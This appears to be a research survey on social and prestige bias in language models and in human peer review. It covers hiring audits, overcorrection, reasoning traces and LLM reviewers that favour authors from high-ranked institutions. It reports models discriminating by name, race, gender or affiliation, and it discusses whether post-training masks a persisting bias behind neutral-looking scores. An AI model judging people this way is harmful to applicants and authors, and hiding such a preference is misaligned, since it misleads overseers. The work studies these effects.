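The word-association test adapts a method from psychology that measures how quickly people pair words. A model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. If the words concern weddings and offices, the score is:

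bias = N(Julia, wedding) / N(Julia) + N(Ben, office) / N(Ben) − 1

N(Julia, wedding) is the number of wedding words the model gave to Julia, and N(Julia) is the total number of words it gave her. The score is 1 if every choice follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no overall preference and −1 if every choice goes against it.

In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were in science and mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. This list alone is weak evidence of bias, because about one in seven random equal splits would be at least this stereotyped. In another example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words on a list with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Chance is a much less likely explanation for this result,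 because a random equal split would produce it on average once in 12,870 attempts.

The relative-decision test checks whether the same associations appear in the model's decisions. In one version, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then suggests who should lead which. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 50% is neutral.

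Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four models based on Meta's Llama. They covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 33,600 different prompts. On average, the models favoured the stereotype in both tests, and each test showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The decisions were less biased than the word associations and varied more. Some models refused to answer, but only in the decision test, where refusals made up about 20% of the responses. Larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but decision bias had no clear relationship with size.

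GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet it tended to assign the management workshop to Ben. It also largely failed to identify the bias when the team asked it to check its own responses. The way the question is asked may matter, since in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately identified the bias in its word associations when the researchers prompted it to reconsider.

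*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found the same split between stated and indirect answers. Models showed no bias when researchers asked them directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", whichever language the test used.

### How well associations predict decisions

To test whether GPT-4's word associations affect its decisions, Bai and colleagues had it complete a word-association task and a decision task in a single prompt. They then checked whether more stereotyped word lists went with more stereotyped decisions. Each increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (95% confidence interval about 2.1 to 3.4). If GPT-4 made the discriminatory decision half the time at a score of 0, it would make it about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

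The relationship is substantial, but the design probably makes it look stronger than it would be in practice. GPT-4 made each decision with its own word list in the context, so it may simply have stayed consistent with what it had just written. The decisions also mirrored the content of the word lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge makes them less like real decisions. The team ran this analysis mainly on GPT-4, with an initial check on one small Llama model.

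GPT-4's answers were less biased when the researchers asked for a yes or no about one person instead of a choice between two. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. The model can approve of everyone when it judges people one at a time, but not when it has to choose between them. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may add to the difference, because it often relies on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the same pattern held for research, a model might give two papers equal scores when it read them separately, but still prefer the one from a famous university when it had to rank them.

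### From online images to CVs

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) follows one association from online material to a model's judgements. According to the US census, there is no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. Yet women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. In the film database IMDb, where the team could check celebrities' true ages, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men.

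The IMDb figure describes real people, so it may reflect whom the film industry hires more than how websites portray women. The comparison with the census is approximate, because the census doesn't publish ages by gender for individual occupations, so the team had to compare whole industries. In production and service work, however, women were older than men in every census year the team examined, while Google Images showed men as older.

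Text contains the same association. The team measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early open model from OpenAI, linked 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with gender and age. The more strongly it linked a category with men, the more strongly it tended to link that category with older people (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models showed a similar pattern.

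Guilbeault and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write CVs for people in 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. Within the prompt, only the name could account for these differences. The result was similar when the prompt gave no name and the model chose the applicant's gender itself.

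Finally, the model scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each additional year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, a difference of 0.8 points over 20 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

The writing step is good evidence that a name alone can change what a model assumes about someone's career. The scoring step is weaker evidence, because the CVs differed in content as well as in name. An older man's CV may have scored higher because the model had given him more experience. The effect of age on the scores was also tiny. At 0.04 points a year, the 1.6-year age gap would account for only about 0.06 points. The researchers also didn't retrain a model on different text, so they showed that online material and models share an association, not that one caused the other.

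### Résumé audits disagree about the direction

A counterfactual audit of hiring gives the same résumé different names, so differences in content can't explain the results. Some audits find the familiar discrimination against women and minorities, as we would expect if models simply copied human prejudice. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes tests in which language models retrieved résumés, much as a search engine would. The models favored White-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

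Other audits have found a more complicated pattern. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men with the same qualifications. The team's VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than White men, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

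These gaps are small, but a cut-off can turn them into different outcomes. If an employer considered only applicants who scored at least 80, about 35% of the total, the bias would raise a Black woman's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4. Averaging over gender would hide most of this. Black applicants as a whole scored only about 0.07 points below White applicants, because the advantage for Black women over White women offset much of the penalty for Black men.

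In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They matched 6,006 real job advertisements with pairs of applicants who differed only in name, for 24,024 pairs per model, and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo invited applicants with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-associated names, compared with a 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human employers. None of the newer models significantly favoured White applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants. The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap favours White or male applicants, and the last column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which only one applicant was invited.

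| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs decided differently |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
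| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Both gaps for GPT-5.4 mini, and the race gap for Claude 3 Haiku, could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, and the direction of its bias seems to depend on the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, but favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict between two earlier audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias in its résumé screening, and the other found none.

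The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score applicants. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six open models and found that "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, lowered women's scores. Language that stresses cooperation and relationships partly reversed this effect. Phrases that hint at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White applicants by much more. An audit that uses only neutral advertisements could miss these effects.

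Several audits from 2026 include more capable models, and most find an advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) compared men and women with identical qualifications in a Japanese setting. The advantage for women was 0.38 standard deviations in GPT-4o, 0.34 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.15 in DeepSeek-V3. In Llama 3.3 it was 0.07, which was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

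*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the broadest of these audits, covering 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 177 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants 70,800 times. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, but disabled applicants 6% less often than others. In experiments with human employers, women receive 4% more positive responses, Black applicants 32% fewer and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The models therefore exaggerated the human pattern for gender, reversed it for race and weakened it for disability.

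### Is this overcorrection?

Many newer models favour groups that human employers have often disadvantaged. A common explanation, which VoxDev and Gao and colleagues both suggest, is that developers overcorrected when they trained models not to discriminate against certain groups. Comparing finished models cannot confirm this, because the models also differ in size, pretraining text and much else.

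Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their pretrained versions. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large. It also made the penalty for disabled applicants about 2.5 times as large, which is hard to explain as an attempt to help disadvantaged groups. The team looked for an explanation in the safety conversations used to post-train Olmo 3. Material that argued for the equal standing of disabled people was 34% less common than similar material about gender and 40% less common than similar material about race. This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups whose equality is defended most often in the training data, but the evidence is a correlation across three groups.

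Two results are evidence against simple overcorrection. The pretrained models already leaned slightly towards women and Black applicants, so post-training amplified an existing preference instead of reversing a prejudice. The pretrained models also barely responded to qualifications, which suggests that they chose almost at random, and a model that chooses at random will show little bias of any kind.

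Post-training also made the weight of each qualification about 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, the influence of gender and race grew only modestly, and the influence of disability shrank. Much of the amplification may come from models learning to do the task at all. If so, less of it would be due to fairness training specifically, though the final decisions would be no fairer.

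To confirm overcorrection, researchers would have to post-train several copies of one pretrained model on data that differ only in how much material about discrimination they contain. If the copy trained without this material disadvantaged Black applicants, and adding more of it first removed the gap and then reversed it, that would be strong evidence of overcorrection. If every copy favoured Black applicants equally, something other than this material would be the cause. Olmo 3 would suit such an experiment because its training data are public.

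### When only the claimed source changes

Unlike hiring, reviewing involves judging a text rather than a person. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether models judge the same text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Four models assessed 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, sometimes with no source and sometimes attributed to another model or a person of a stated nationality. The models' judgements were very similar when no source was given. All four agreed less with statements attributed to a Chinese person, and the effect was particularly strong in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

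DeepSeek's result makes it unlikely that the models simply favour their developers' country. The experiment resembles a review with a changed author line, except that the statements were short and often political. An author's nationality might lead a model to read a political statement differently, but it would be much less relevant to a mathematical proof. The experiment also cannot show whether the effect came from pretraining or post-training.

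### Written reasoning can reduce or carry bias

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might let them notice and correct a stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found some support for this on Bai and colleagues' word-association test, although, as the title indicates, reasoning did not help in every case.

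*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined 250,976 pieces of reasoning from two Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions gave enough information to answer, while for others the right answer was "unknown". The team counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype. Another model then labelled behaviours in the reasoning, such as making unsupported assumptions about a group or "overthinking", the team's term for repeatedly returning to the same options.

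Only 0.72% of the Qwen3 answers were biased. Overthinking was the strongest predictor of bias, particularly when the question lacked information, and longer reasoning alone could not explain the link. Openly stereotyped assumptions did not predict biased answers overall, though they mattered more when information was missing. When overthinking occurred with such an assumption, or with outside claims about a group, up to 30% of the answers were biased, more than 40 times the average rate. Checking the reasoning only for offensive language would therefore miss many of the biased answers.

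This doesn't prove that overthinking causes bias. A model may hesitate because a question is difficult, and difficult questions may produce more stereotyped answers anyway. The written reasoning may also differ from the calculation that determined the answer. Instructions to watch for bias greatly reduced biased answers but strengthened the remaining link between overthinking and bias. The results suggest that a review of research can be free of rude remarks about a university even though the university affected the score.

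### Equal averages, unequal treatment

In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4 mini invited one applicant to an interview and rejected the other in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs, although their profiles differed only in name. The White applicant got the interview in 871 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 904. Because these decisions almost cancel out, the model's average race gap is −0.14 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero and makes it look like one of the fairest models in the audit. Gender shows the same pattern, with 1,738 decisions that favoured only the man and 1,684 that favoured only the woman.

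GPT-5.4 mini is fairer on group averages than Gemma 4 31B, whose decisions significantly favoured Black applicants. But Gemma made different decisions in only 547 pairs, less than a third as many as GPT-5.4 mini. An applicant who wants a decision that doesn't depend on their name would therefore be better off with Gemma.

Race may or may not explain the 1,775 pairs. GPT-5.4 mini might favour White applicants for some jobs and Black applicants for others, or it might be so close to the border between yes and no in many cases that any change of name could change the decision. The audit cannot distinguish these possibilities because Gao and colleagues never compared two names that shared both race and gender. One could test this by swapping one White-associated name for another of the same gender, and likewise for Black-associated names. If about 7.4% of the decisions still differed, the model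 would be sensitive to names in general. If far fewer did, race would be affecting individual decisions despite the equal averages. In both cases, some applicants would lose an interview because of their name.

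## Status bias among human reviewers

Résumé audits show that a name can change a model's decision, and peer review experiments show that it can change a human reviewer's too. The human effect matters because models can learn from the large amount of text produced by reviews and the careers that depend on them.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in review as a violation of impartiality, which means applying the same criteria in the same way to every submission. Reviewers with a hierarchical bias favour higher-status authors, whatever the reviewers' own status. Reviewers with a homophilic bias favour authors who resemble them. For example, a reviewer at a small Brazilian university would show hierarchical bias by trusting a paper more because it comes from Harvard, and homophilic bias by going easier on fellow Brazilians.

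There is some evidence that people in peer review favour others like themselves. Helmer, Schottdorf and colleagues (2017), in *Gender bias in scholarly peer review*, studied 9,000 editors and 43,000 reviewers of the Frontiers journals and found that editors of both genders tended to appoint reviewers of their own gender. *The present and future of peer review* cites research in which manuscripts did better when reviewer and author shared a gender, a country of origin or a scientific lineage. In a training corpus, a preference for similar people can be hard to distinguish from a preference for status. For example, if every reviewer favoured only authors from their own country and most reviewers were American, the reviews as a whole would favour American authors.

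Status can also build on itself, because recognition brings attention and resources, which bring more recognition. A real difference in ability may start this process, but it can continue without one. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get too much credit, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more.

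### The same manuscript under different names

Famous authors may write better papers, so a higher acceptance rate for them doesn't prove bias. Like counterfactual audits, experiments avoid this problem by changing only what reviewers see about the authors.

Kanu Okike and colleagues invented a manuscript about communication and safety during surgery, which an orthopaedic journal sent out for review. It named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers, 62 saw the names and 57 did not. Acceptance was recommended by 87% of those who saw the names and 68% of those who did not, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). Okike says in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that reviewers who saw the names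 also rated the manuscript about one point higher on a ten-point scale, a significant difference in seven of eight categories.

The manuscript contained five deliberate errors, and reviewers in both groups found fewer than one on average. Famous names had no visible effect on how many errors reviewers caught, but a difference would have been hard to detect because they caught so few. No version named unknown authors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fame from the effect of seeing any name.

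In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied 500 submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and institutions. Nearly every paper received two reviews from each group. They estimated each paper's quality from the reviews by the group that didn't see the authors' details, then looked for other features that predicted a positive verdict from reviewers who did.

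Having a famous author, defined as someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 papers overall, multiplied a paper's odds of a positive verdict by 1.63. Having an author from one of the world's top 50 universities for computer science multiplied them by 1.58, and having one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. These effects would raise a 30% chance of a positive verdict to about 41%, 40% and 47% respectively. Seeing the names shifted reviewers' approval towards some papers and away from others, but did not make them kinder overall. Average scores did not differ significantly between reviewers who saw the names and those who did not.

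*The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods. One weakness is that reviewers bid for papers, and those who saw the authors' names bid more often for papers from top universities and companies. Some may have received a famous author's paper because they already liked that author's work. The measure of quality was also rough, since the scores of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, this measure would miss part of the difference, which the analysis could then attribute to fame.

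In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested a much larger gap in status. They used a finance paper by two members of their team: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not explain a difference. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 submitted reports. In the cleanest comparison, which covers 313 of these reports, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or no one. The table shows what the reviewers recommended.

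| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Nobody | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Showing reviewers Smith's name cut the share of rejections by more than half compared with the anonymous version, while showing them Inoua's raised it by 17 percentage points. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although the data were the same. Huber and colleagues liken this to the halo effect, in which one favourable impression of a person leads people to judge everything else about them more favourably.

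This was a single paper with an extreme contrast between its authors, and the penalty for an unknown author may be smaller in practice. When the invitation itself named Inoua, those who agreed to review the paper were milder. His disadvantage compared with anonymous review was then no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

### Weaker and conflicting results

Smaller differences in prestige may have little effect, at least on how scientists judge abstracts. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract. The affiliation listed on it was a high-status American university, a lower-status American university or a lower-status university elsewhere. On a scale from 4 to 20, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out average differences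 larger than about 0.3 points. Only two of 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. One of those two went against the high-status university.

The experiment was much larger than Okike's, but the ratings had no consequences, and participants read an abstract instead of a full paper. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that bias could be stronger when reviewers have more at stake. Scientists might also skip work from little-known institutions without reading it, and an experiment that assigns participants what to read cannot detect this.

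Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review, about 18 of them on hiding authors' identities. Boudreau concludes that knowing who wrote a paper changes reviewers' behaviour, but not always in the same direction. In an experiment with about 1,500 submissions to the *American Economic Review*, the journal accepted 14.1% of papers under single-blind review and 10.6% under double-blind review. The top five departments did about equally well under both systems. The drop was largest for groups such as authors from universities ranked 6 to 50, though most estimates for individual groups were imprecise. At the *British Medical Journal*, by contrast, hiding authors' identities roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection.

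Reviewers also disagree widely for reasons unrelated to status. Timothy Pleskac and colleagues had 530 conference abstracts reviewed under both single-blind and double-blind systems. Under single-blind review, each step up in the coauthors' average seniority raised scores by about 0.19 standard deviations, an effect that largely disappeared under double-blind review. But in INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Pleskac calls the variation between reviewers "by far the strongest effect". This variation may matter more than bias to an author, but for a model trained on thousands of reviews, random disagreements would largely cancel out, while even a small consistent bias would remain.

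Evidence of bias against women is less consistent. *Peer review and gender bias* (Squazzoni, Bravo and colleagues, 2021) examined 145 journals, with about 1.7 million authors and 740,000 referees, and found that referees and editors treated manuscripts by women somewhat more favourably. The study did not measure the manuscripts' quality, so women could still have faced bias if their papers were better on average. *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals* (Fox and Paine, 2019) examined more than 23,000 ecology and evolution manuscripts and found that those with female first authors received slightly worse review scores. Differences in authors' roles seemed to explain part of the gap. Tomkins and colleagues found no significant effect of gender in their own experiment, but found a significant effect against women when they combined their results with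 those of earlier experiments.

### Does the bias appear in the wording of reviews?

A language model can learn from what reviewers write as well as from their scores. Manzoor and Shah (2020), in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, looked for bias in the wording of public reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR used single-blind review in 2017 and double-blind review from 2018. Manzoor and Shah compared papers that had at least one author at a US or Canadian institution with all other papers.

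They trained a simple classifier to guess a paper's group from the words in its reviews. A correct guess doesn't prove bias, because the two groups may work on different topics, which would also affect the wording. They therefore trained another classifier to guess the group from the paper's abstract, and divided one performance by the other:

disparity = performance on reviews / performance on abstracts

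If reviewers write differently because they know where the authors work, this ratio should fall when the conference hides that information. It fell by 0.166 between 2017 and 2018 (95% confidence interval 0.063 to 0.270) and did not change significantly in the next two years, when review stayed double-blind. The average rating advantage of papers with an American or Canadian author also fell, from 0.665 points in 2017 to 0.297 in 2018, on a scale from 1 to 10. Manzoor and Shah found no significant gender bias in the text or the ratings.

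This is good evidence that knowing the authors' affiliations affected the wording, although another change between 2017 and 2018 could have affected the two groups differently. The method doesn't identify which words reflected the bias. It also doesn't isolate the effect of prestige, because the groups mix famous and little-known institutions. Since ICLR's organisers came almost entirely from the United States and Canada, reviewers may have favoured people like themselves.

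### How academic status enters a training corpus

Public reviews are the most direct route for this bias to reach language models, because anyone can match the judgements in them with the papers' authors, as Manzoor and Shah did. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) cites a study of ICLR in which reviewers criticised the writing more harshly when the authors worked in countries where English is less widely spoken. A model trained on such reviews could learn to expect poor writing from authors in those countries.

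Models can also learn about status from citations and news coverage, from university rankings, which order institutions explicitly, and from biographies, which mention employers alongside prizes and achievements. How much each contributes to what a model learns about prestige is unknown, but Howell and colleagues found evidence that news and early drafts matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six out of ten journal articles published after its training data ended. The team traced this to preprints, working papers and media coverage that had circulated earlier.

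Some of this text records biased judgements, such as a referee doubting a result only because it comes from an unfamiliar university. Other text accurately reports differences between universities, such as one publishing 5,000 papers last year and another publishing 200. Both kinds can strengthen a model's link between the larger university and good research, so removing every prejudiced sentence from a corpus would not remove the link. A model could still use the publication counts to judge a manuscript, even though they reveal little about it.

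True facts can also result from earlier bias. Suppose a laureate and a novice each submit ten papers of equal quality, and each paper is judged by one reviewer who behaves like those in Huber and colleagues' experiment. About eight of the laureate's papers and three or four of the novice's would get past the first round. Their publication lists would differ greatly, and a model that learned this difference would have learned something true about their records but misleading about their ability.

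Models do not always learn accurately how academic careers differ with university prestige. Howell and colleagues had an OpenAI model invent CVs for academics at universities of high and low prestige, then compared the CVs with national data. The CVs exaggerated some real differences in careers and reversed the actual relationship between prestige and tenure.

### Models trained on human reviews

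Fine-tuning a model on human reviews, or training it further so that it reviews as people do, seems an obvious way to pass on the reviewers' status bias, but no published study appears to have tested whether this happens. Audits of model reviewers, such as the one by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, have found affiliation bias, but they don't compare the same model before and after fine-tuning on reviews.

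A model could learn the reviewers' bias directly if its training examples include the authors' names and affiliations. Without them, it cannot connect a particular university with a rating, though it might still learn to favour the topics or writing style common at prestigious institutions.

A model could learn to favour certain affiliations even from double-blind reviews, if developers added the author lines back. At ICLR, the original gap in ratings shrank by 0.369 points when the conference hid the authors, and Manzoor and Shah attribute this part to bias. The remaining 0.297 points may reflect differences in quality or topic, or reviewers may have recognised some authors from preprints. An American or Canadian affiliation would still help a model predict the rating, unless the manuscript's text fully explained the remaining gap. The model could then raise a paper's score because of where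 its author worked, even if the reviewers it learned from had not known the author's affiliation.

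## Status bias when models review papers

A model can learn about academic prestige from reviews, rankings, citations or news. Whatever the source, an audit can test whether prestige affects the model's judgement of a paper. Most audits so far have found that models favour famous authors or institutions, but the size of the effect varies widely, partly because the audits measure different things.

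### How a counterfactual audit works

In peer review, a counterfactual audit has a model rate the same paper p under two author descriptions, m and m′, in separate requests:

effect on one paper = rating(p, m) − rating(p, m′)

Averaging this difference over many papers shows whether changing the author moves ratings in a consistent direction or only makes them jump about.

Models are easier to audit this way than human employers. As Howell and colleagues note, an employer would notice getting the same résumé twice, so hiring experiments need many different résumés, which may differ in quality. Nothing carries over between separate requests to a model, so researchers can have it review the same manuscript thousands of times.

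The effect combines all the differences between m and m′. If one line names an American at MIT and the other an Ethiopian at the University of Gondar, the gap could come from the university, the country or the name. Many audits also include an anonymous version, which shows whether one author gets a bonus or the other a penalty.

The choice between hard and soft ratings can also affect whether a small bias is detected. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 6 under one author line and 55% under another, with the remaining probability on a rating of 5. The hard rating is 6 both times, but the soft ratings are 5.60 and 5.55.

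### Sixteen institutions and nine models

For *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues took 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, six accepted and six rejected from each of 21 subfields. They chose eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT, ETH Zurich and Tsinghua University, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as Henan University and the University of Lagos. They paired each institution with a man's name and a woman's name, both common in its country, to make 32 author lines. Each model reviewed every paper once with each author line, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 comparisons per paper between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked institution.

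The table shows how often each side received the higher hard rating for the accepted papers, as a percentage of all comparisons.

| Model | Release | Higher-ranked wins | Lower-ranked wins | Tie |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 78.5 |
| Mistral Small | September 2024 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 80.5 |
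| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 94.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | January 2025 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 12.8 | 9.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | February 2025 | 25.2 | 7.4 | 67.4 |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 22.7 | 9.8 | 67.5 |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked institutions, including for rejected papers. The 256 comparisons for each paper reuse the same 32 reviews, so they are not independent. But the team also ran a test that counted papers instead of comparisons, apparently leaving out ties. In that test, the higher-ranked side won between 64.5% and 94.2% of the papers, depending on the model, and every result was significantly above 50%.

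A win rate does not show the size of a gap, because it counts a one-point win the same as a three-point win. Hard ratings are whole numbers, so every win was by at least one point. If every win was by exactly one point, the average advantage was 0.252 − 0.074, or about 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, in Gemini and less than 0.01 in the two Llama models. Some gaps were larger. For example, Gemini rated a paper on autonomous driving 8 with a Peking University affiliation and 6 with a University of Lagos affiliation. If such cases mostly favoured the higher-ranked side, these averages are minimums.

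The higher-ranked institutions are in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and China, while half of the lower-ranked ones are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam. The names match the countries, so part of the overall gap could be a reaction to nationality or ethnicity.

Savannah State University's authors had the same names as those at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, but in five of the nine models it won less often than any other institution, including the African ones. A foreign name or country therefore can't explain the whole effect. However, Savannah State is a historically Black university, so even this comparison may not isolate the effect of rank.

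The preference also varied by subfield. Averaged over the models, the gap between the two groups' win rates was 9.6 percentage points for papers that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. It was 1.4 points in neuroscience and cognitive science, where only three of the nine models favoured the higher-ranked group.

The written reviews sometimes mention the author's institution. QwQ-32B often called a famous one "a good sign". In one review, it wrote that it did not recognise Dong A University in Vietnam as a top institution, "but that shouldn't bias the review". But it still gave the paper a 6, compared with a 7 when the affiliation was MIT. The team selected these excerpts as illustrations, so they do not show how often affiliation enters the reasoning.

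Macharla Vasu and colleagues write that all nine models came out before the ICLR 2025 submission deadline in October 2024, but several came out later. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, so the newer models may have trained on some of them. This could not by itself create a gap between the two author lines, because the paper is the same under both. It might shrink the gap if the model had memorised the verdict or detected that the listed author was not the real one. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) avoids the problem by using submissions to ICLR 2026, whose September 2025 deadline came after the training data of both tested models ended.

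### Does post-training mask the bias?

The preference looks much larger in soft ratings. In Ministral 8B, the higher-ranked institutions won 4.3% of the comparisons under hard ratings and 68.6% under soft ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made the stated scores look neutral while the underlying probabilities stayed skewed.

Rounding alone could produce much of this contrast. Soft ratings of 5.60 and 5.55 become a tie when the model reports only its most probable score, whether or not anyone has trained it to hide a preference. When soft ratings break the ties, higher- and lower-ranked institutions both win more often. In Ministral 8B, the share won by the lower-ranked institutions rose from 1.5% to 26.6%.

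Leaving out the ties makes the comparison fairer. The next table gives the percentage of the remaining pairs that the higher-ranked side won, for the accepted papers and the seven models with soft ratings.

| Model | Ties, hard | Ties, soft | Higher-ranked share of non-ties, hard | Higher-ranked share of non-ties, soft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5 | 12.5 | 56 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 15.5 | 61 | 67 |
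| Mistral Small | 80.5 | 4.9 | 72 | 69 |
| Ministral 8B | 94.2 | 4.8 | 74 | 72 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 76.9 | 2.7 | 59 | 54 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 77.8 | 2.9 | 58 | 55 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.5 | 20.5 | 70 | 63 |

In five of the seven models, the soft ratings favoured the higher-ranked institutions slightly less than the hard ratings did. They favoured them more only in the two Llama models, where the hard figures are based on the few pairs that were not ties. So the soft ratings mostly show the same preference in many more pairs, rather than a stronger preference. This doesn't rule out masking, because soft ratings also turn tiny random differences into wins, which pulls the higher-ranked institutions' share of wins towards 50%.

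Researchers would need the pretrained version of each model to test directly whether post-training masks the bias. If it does, the gap in hard ratings should be smaller after post-training, while the average gap in soft ratings, measured in points, should stay about the same. All nine models in the audit were post-trained, so its results don't allow this comparison.

Soft gaps can still affect authors because many applications pick the model's answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. In the example with 60% and 55%, the first author would get a 6 in about 60 of 100 reviews and the second in about 55.

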